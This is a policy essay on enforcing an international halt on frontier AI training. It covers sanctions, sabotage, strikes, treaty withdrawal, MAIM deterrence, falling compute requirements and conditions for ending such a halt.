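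Iran's case was more encouraging but just as slow. The first UN sanctions on its nuclear programme came in December 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits in July 2015. Over those eight and a half years, it went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. That period is more than twenty times as long as the 145 days in the example above.

Some economic measures take effect immediately. The parties could switch off chips on their own territory that the defector's companies rent (perhaps about a million H100-equivalents in China's case) and refuse to renew the licences of any locked chips. They should do both on the first day because these steps shrink the defector's project without anyone crossing a border.

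### Sabotage the project

The best-known precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

A crude attack on a training run would achieve even less. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a crash might set them back only a few hours. Silent corruption is more damaging. If it began on day 50 of a 145-day run and the engineers noticed on day 100, they would have to go back to the last clean copy and lose 50 days of training.

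This kind of attack needs access to the defector's systems, which takes long preparation, and a government planning an open breach would probably disconnect its data centres from the internet first. Sabotage would also have to be repeated to maintain a halt, because each attack delays the defector by only weeks or months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether repeated sabotage is viable and warns that slow-moving governments may not develop the methods in time.

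### Seize or destroy the chips

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Although Iran wasn't trying to stop AI, the strikes are the best evidence of what a small attack does to a large data centre.

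The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. More than six months later, a damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Some customers lost data permanently, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If it did, the March drones may not have caused the whole outage there.

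But the strikes caused only local and limited disruption, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. A defector with many sites could also move its work, so the parties would have to destroy most of its chips.

| Defector's stock (H100-equivalents) | Time for a 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run | Time after losing 90% of the chips | Loss needed to make the run take two years |
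|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 4 years | 80% |
| 1.12 million (Chinese companies) | 13 days | 4 months | 98% |
| 14.5 million (on American soil) | 1 day | 10 days | 99.9% |

Bombing would work best against the states that are easiest to stop by other means. Even an attack that destroyed nine-tenths of the chips in China or the United States would gain little time.

Seizing chips is gentler when a ship or a foreign warehouse holds them. Inside the defector's own territory it would take an invasion.

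### Delay or prevention?

A strike prevents a project only if the target can't or won't rebuild. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria, which had depended on North Korean help, never replaced it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

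Bombing can also end inspections. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed it for four days over its failure to cooperate with inspections. The inspectors didn't return for four years. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at months. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to just below weapons grade. Israel and the United States were bombing Iran again eight months after the American strikes.

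For a compute halt, the comparison suggests that strikes without an embargo would only delay a project. A Gulf state that lost its chips couldn't replace them if the parties controlled the supply. China has its own chip factories, so it could replace lost chips unless the parties bombed the factories too. China would also have a strong reason to build the replacement data centres underground. Emirati officials have already suggested doing this, despite the enormous cost.

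### End the halt and race

The parties' remaining option is to restart their own training programmes. If that takes six months, they will be too late to beat a well-prepared defector with a large stock of chips. Racing also only reduces the chance that the defector wins alone, and doesn't stop the defector.

Carrying out a threat to race would punish everyone, including parties with no chance of winning. If each racer independently has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second racer raises a bystander's risk from 15 to about 28 percent. Small states that gave up chips to join the halt would have good reason to object.

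No government has tried any of these measures against an AI project, so the results and risks in the next table are judgements based on the precedents.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Likely result | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm and demand a stop | About a week | May stop a government that is bluffing or bargaining | Very low |
| Cut off rented and locked chips | Days | Shrinks the project | Low |
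| Sanctions | Years | Unlikely to stop a determined state before breakout | Low |
| Sabotage | Days, with access prepared in advance | Weeks or months of delay | Moderate |
| Strikes or seizure | Hours to days | Could stop a small state; would delay a large one | High, and extreme against a nuclear power |
| Resume racing | About six months | Denies the defector an easy win | Moderate, and rising as the race continues |

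Sanctions are safer than strikes but take longer to work, so the response depends on how soon the state could break out. Against a state with 20,000 H100-equivalents and a two-year breakout time, the parties have time to start gently. Against a state with a million, they would have to spend the first week cutting off its foreign chips and preparing to restart their own programmes.

### Leaving with a year's notice

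A government can also leave legally. Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as does the Chemical Weapons Convention. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under that convention. During those months, the parties help certify that the departing state will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. Under their supervision, it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

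A state may leave the treaty but may not take its chips with it. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal rule they could readily find. A state that has left also remains subject to Protective Actions, much as the Security Council sanctioned North Korea after it withdrew from the NPT.

A government that is leaving to race won't voluntarily destroy the hardware it needs. The rule is more useful as an early test of intentions, but a year is too long for that. A state that stalled for the whole notice period could complete the forbidden run twice with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The draft would be safer if it required the chips to be shut down within days of the notice and left the rest of the year for moving or destroying them. The parties could then treat a refusal in the first week as an open breach.

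### Who decides when the defector is the United States or China?

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto on its Executive Council. This is awkward if one accuses the other, because the accused government could block both the inspection of its own site and a finding that it had broken the treaty. It must also approve the individual inspectors, although the parties would keep lists of acceptable people to speed this up.

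*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative text on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, avoids the veto. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, and a majority can order an inspection or find a violation. Eight governments could therefore rule against China or the United States. But they might be unable to enforce the ruling, and either country might refuse to join a treaty under which it could lose such a vote.

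In both drafts, Article XII lets any single party with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence act without first going through the council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and can include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The party must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In practice, if one superpower defected, the other would decide how to respond.

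This avoids paralysis but makes a mistaken attack more likely. If ten governments each independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a state was about to build superintelligence, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would do so. The legal basis is also uncertain. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it permits striking first. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak. A holdout that never signed also wouldn't be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

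The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a better model for the milder penalties because no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. Under a halt, penalties could similarly start after five days unless both Washington and Beijing voted to suspend them.

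### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, starting with covert operations and escalating to physical attacks if necessary. Expecting this should deter each side from making a bid for dominance.

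The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the prospect of losing a project deters a state whether or not the saboteur can be identified. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation, keep their projects visible to one another and avoid hardening data centres in ways that look threatening. They see this as a way to gain some years to set up more reliable verification.

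Critics say nobody would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask which step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point when a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human involvement. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

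A halt would largely solve this problem by writing the red lines down. Expelling inspectors or starting a run far above the limit would be a clear breach. A defector could still exceed the limit in small steps, because few governments would bomb a data centre over a run of 1.1×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>.

The two sides also disagree about how fast fully automated research would move. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, thinks it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, even the draft's six-day procedure could be too slow, and the parties would have to act before the research began.

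*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to sabotage threats mainly because states have poor visibility into each other's AI projects. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage it by mistake. They might also miss a better algorithm, just as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Each government might then strike early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that sharing information would reduce them. Their answer is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that sabotage threats would be stable enough to enforce a halt.

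Wildeford and Delaney also warn that states might be able to disperse or bury their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier sites are too large and hot to bury easily. If better security stopped spies and hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

Researchers at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, raised a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. The same holds in the worked example, where at a perceived danger of 0.15, racing alone is worth 70 points and a mutual halt 40. If sabotage merely returns the defector to 40, trying is worthwhile as long as the defector has any chance of success. To deter it, sabotage that works half the time would have to take away another 30 points, and sabotage that works 80 percent of the time another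 7.5. Destroying hardware worth some $50 billion per gigawatt would inflict part of that loss, but corrupting a training run would inflict very little.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected its rivals to respond with escalating sabotage. Even if one did, they say, the threat of sabotage would force it to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. So MAIM might slow a defector it failed to deter, but a halt requires the defector to stop.

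Work from 2026 gives further reasons for doubt. *AI Security Priorities* calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy. It recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to attacks on American AI infrastructure. Such a commitment would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win a war. A government might also enter the crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

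### Make the threat believable beforehand

A state decides whether to break the halt by predicting how the others will respond, so a response they improvise afterwards won't deter it. It will notice that a party that attacks the defector bears most of the burden of enforcement, while every party shares the benefit. If the attacker loses 20 points by striking, and each of ten parties, including the attacker, gains 10 points of safety, the group is 80 points better off. But the attacker is 10 points worse off, so each party would rather leave the strike to another.

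A nuclear-armed defector can also retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, where a first strike is worthwhile only if its value exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 122 when π is 0.9, or 1,020 when π is 0.5. In the AI race, by contrast, the loser can't retaliate once the winner dominates it, so the prospect of disaster doesn't deter anyone. Enforcers have to act before the project succeeds, when the defector can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

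Suppose a strike has an even chance of ending a project that carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The strike would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points, so a government that considers nuclear war equally bad should strike only if the chance of causing one is below 7.5 percent. If the government puts the project's chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, the limit falls to 2.5 percent, and at 40 percent it rises to 20 percent. Fear of domination would raise these limits. Even so, a president who says that the risks "won't happen" can hardly persuade Beijing that he would risk a nuclear war to prevent them. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that China's leaders, too, might prefer the risk of American domination to a war.

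A government's threat to resume racing is easier to believe when it would do better by racing than by waiting. At a danger of 0.15, a government whose rival has restarted gets 27.5 points by racing and −15 by waiting. But if a second racer adds enough danger, as in Gan's riskier scenario, waiting becomes the better choice, and the most frightened governments can't credibly threaten to race.

The parties could make enforcement more believable by agreeing in advance to share the cost of sanctions and compensate whichever members suffer most from the defector's retaliation. Scher and colleagues also mention arrangements that would avoid a bombing campaign. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the chips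 if the owner withdrew.

A kill switch would be quick, and using it would probably be less provocative than a missile strike. But a rival, or a hacker who stole the codes, could also use it to shut down a country's AI services in an unrelated crisis, and neither army would want to depend on chips that the other side could destroy. Data centres in third countries carry less of that risk, provided the host is strong enough to refuse a superpower that demands its chips back.

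## Keep the halt working as less compute is needed

A halt can weaken even if nobody breaks it. Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, so a stock of chips that was too small to matter in the first year may be dangerous by the third. A holdout with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years to complete a training run of 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If progress cuts the compute required to a third each year, the same holdout could train an equally capable model in about 16 months starting one year into the halt, or in about five months starting two years in.

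### How fast does the requirement fall?

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14), which is a 2.8-fold fall each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining.

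Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then compared Meta's Llama models within families that share a training recipe but differ in size. This showed how much extra compute alone raises the score, and they credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which family is used. It is fourfold with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

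MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

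The next table shows how long the 10,000-chip holdout would need at three of these rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months | 54 days |
| 6-fold | 4 years | 8 months | 40 days | 7 days |
| 16-fold | 4 years | 3 months | 6 days | 8 hours |

A patient holdout would wait for better methods before it started training. At threefold progress, its best plan is to wait 16 months and then train for 11, finishing 27 months into the halt. At sixfold progress it finishes in about 20 months, and at sixteenfold in about 15. A two-year halt would therefore end before this holdout finished only at the slowest of the three rates.

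The largest pool of compute that a two-year halt can leave outside shrinks from 20,000 H100-equivalents to about 13,000 at threefold progress, 5,400 at sixfold and 1,200 at sixteenfold. A five-year halt is much harder to protect, because it could leave out only about 490 H100-equivalents at threefold progress and about 25 at sixfold.

The catch-up rates are probably too high for a halt meant to prevent superintelligence, because a holdout can't copy or distil a model that nobody has built. They are more relevant to a holdout trying to match the best models that existed when the halt began. The rates are also noisy. Anson Ho, the lead author of the first two estimates, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that one of the lines behind the catch-up figures falls 30,000-fold a year because so few models define it. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent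 range of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking comfort from several estimates that agree on three or four times a year, since they measure different things.

### Would progress continue during a halt?

All these rates come from years in which developers kept using more compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale if training compute were held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the leading models. But the estimate assumes researchers keep finding improvements at the same pace, which they might not if they couldn't run large experiments.

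Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main improvements in language models on small training runs. Most made little difference, and all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The big savings came from two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Measured logarithmically, those two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct at 2023's scale. Progress since 2012 may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, compared with 3,360 at 2023's scale.

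If this is right, much of the algorithmic progress came from developers using two ideas at ever larger scales rather than from a stream of new ideas, and a cap on compute would end that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But they are extrapolating from runs of at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to runs more than 10,000 times as large.

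Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. He listed 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, so he thinks caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Both findings could be true, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and his co-authors measure how much each one helped, and the half that needed little compute might have brought only small gains. But the transformer, the most valuable innovation, also needed little compute. Its inventors trained it in 2017 on one machine with eight chips, each far slower than an H100, so the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have allowed it. A halt might still have delayed its adoption, since an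 idea that helps mainly in large runs can look unimpressive in small ones.

Better data may reduce the compute needed more than better algorithms do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it only 1.57-fold a year, and at that rate the 10,000-chip holdout would still need 19 months if it started after two years. Large models may behave differently, because careful filtering helps small models most. The gains from filtering also can't continue forever, since most of the datasets were selected from the same web crawl.

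Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the link between experiments and progress as an equation:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute developers use for experiments. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E in percentage terms, so algorithmic progress keeps its pace only if experiment compute keeps growing.

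Setting β and λ to 1 gives a rough estimate of how much a halt could slow efficiency gains. Suppose efficiency is improving threefold a year when the halt begins. At that pace, it would improve 243-fold in five years. If experiments stopped growing, efficiency would improve about 6.5-fold over the same period. If the halt cut experiments by 90 percent, it would improve only about 1.5-fold, and the 10,000-chip holdout would still need two and a half years for its run.

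That result depends on compute being the bottleneck, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model fails if researchers, human or artificial, can make fast progress without more compute. A halt that leaves existing models running also leaves a large supply of artificial researchers. Ho expects the shortage of compute to hold these researchers back but can't rule out that they would find a way around it. They could also be good at testing which data improves a small model. Progress would probably slow if a halt stopped large experiments, but governments would be unwise to rely on that.

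### Lower the limits

The most direct response is to lower the limits as fast as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4×10<sup>21</sup> after five years, and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below a single H100 during the third year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

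Treaties with higher limits have more room to lower them. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, would take more than six years to come down to 10<sup>24</sup> if algorithms improve threefold a year, but only two and a half years if they improve sixteenfold.

Each cut to the compute threshold would bring in more owners with less to do with frontier AI, such as universities and hospitals, and inspectors would need more staff to visit them. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, then after three years a site with 370 H100-equivalents could do what 10,000 could do at the start, and a site that small would be much harder to tell from an ordinary building. The parties could prepare by registering small clusters from the first day, even if they restricted only large ones. Inspectors would then already know where most of the newly restricted chips were.

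Lowering a limit also requires a decision, which governments with many medium-sized clusters would have reason to delay. The treaty could instead lower the limits automatically each year unless the parties voted to keep them.

### Restrict the research

Chip limits would last longer if AI methods stopped improving, so the MIRI draft restricts research too. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at threefold a year. A jump like that would leave no time to adjust the limits. A method unlike today's deep learning might need so little compute that chip limits would hardly matter.

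The usual objections are that such a ban restricts science and that nobody could verify it. Scher and his co-authors accept that the ban is controversial but call their case for it "primarily a descriptive statement, not a normative one", meaning they see no way to prevent superintelligence without it.

Inspectors would rely on interviews, tip-offs and checks of the medium-sized training runs that the halt allows. Developers could use only approved methods in those runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. These checks should work on a company that wants to profit openly from a discovery, but not on a government that saves its discoveries for a hidden cluster, because it would never use them in a run that inspectors could check.

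A narrow ban could also miss much of the progress. If better data brings most of the gains, the authorities would have to restrict how companies select and clean text, which thousands of ordinary businesses do. The halt is also supposed to give safety researchers time, but their work often uses the same techniques that make models more capable. For example, training models on human ratings, which Paul Christiano and others developed partly for safety, also helped make ChatGPT useful.

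A leaky ban would still help. If it made a year's progress take two years, the compute needed would fall about 16-fold over five years instead of 243-fold.

Restricting publication might achieve part of this with fewer drawbacks, since a holdout can't use a discovery it never hears about. The United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. But secrecy would make it harder to know how far the compute requirement had fallen, and so where to set the limits. The halt's technical body would need its own researchers to find out, and holdouts would have good reason to steal their results.

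### Leaving before the halt collapses

As the compute needed falls, governments will have less confidence that the halt can last. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that expects the agreement to collapse also has a reason to leave before others do.

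In the worked example at a danger of 0.15, a halt that holds is worth 40 points to each side. If whoever restarts first has a 60 percent chance of winning the race that follows, leaving first is worth 36 points and being left behind is worth 19. A government then does better to stay only if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to leave is below 19 percent. If a head start raised the chance of winning to only 55 percent, that limit would rise to 49 percent. The limit also rises if governments fear the technology more. At a danger of 0.40, it is 79 percent even when restarting first gives a 60 percent chance of winning.

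A published end date turns this suspicion into near certainty. If the halt expires on 31 December and everyone expects a race on 1 January, each government would like to start in December, and its rival, knowing this, would like to start in November. Penalties could still deter an early restart, but they wouldn't prevent preparations that break no rule. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1934 Japan began designing the Yamato class, battleships of nearly twice that size, and in December it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The treaty lapsed two years later, and Japan started building the first of these ships within a year.

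AI companies could prepare in similar ways, by buying chips to serve customers, building larger data centres, collecting data and writing the software for their first big run. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year during a five-year halt, it would become 119 times as large. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the combined effect would be like having about 29,000 times as much compute when the limits lifted. Capping the stock of chips would remove the factor of 119, which makes a cap especially valuable if the halt has a known end.

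### Conditions for ending it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the ending provisions of eight earlier treaties, including the main nuclear, biological and ozone agreements. None of the treaties defines the success that would make it unnecessary. The provisions mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then.

Finke then graded seven ways to decide when to relax a halt. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it's a poor guide to whether advanced AI has become safe to build. It also gives companies a date to prepare for and lobby around, and governments might have to extend the restrictions to cover those preparations. A period without AI accidents would be simple to check, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident, and the good behaviour of old models is weak evidence about new ones.

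Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but it is hard to agree on what counts as progress. In one trial that Finke describes, hired testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get past a system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A halt that ended after the first test would have ended too early.

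Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. The plan borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. States committed to research under that convention before agreeing on specific cuts, whereas Finke's limits would apply from the start.

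Letting experts study the problem first is sensible, but five years is a long time to leave a limit unchanged. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a developer that kept to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the fifth year could legally train a model that would take 2.4×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. The new organisation would need the power to lower the limit in the meantime.

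The rule for disagreement is riskier because a government that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the halt expire. It would gain nothing by obstructing if the limits stayed in force until the parties agreed to relax them. Scher and colleagues take that approach and would keep the halt until, for example, researchers had successfully solved alignment problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Some governments would hesitate to join a halt that a rival could prolong indefinitely, which is why Finke gives more weight to preserving sovereignty than to easy verification.

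Finke also wants the limit to rise in steps, which would reduce the reward for stockpiling chips. If the parties tripled it every six months, it would take about three years to go from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A company that bought enough chips for the largest run before the first step would have to leave many of them idle or use them to serve customers. Inspectors would have to stay until the last step, and the parties could stop raising the limit if the newer models proved harder to control.
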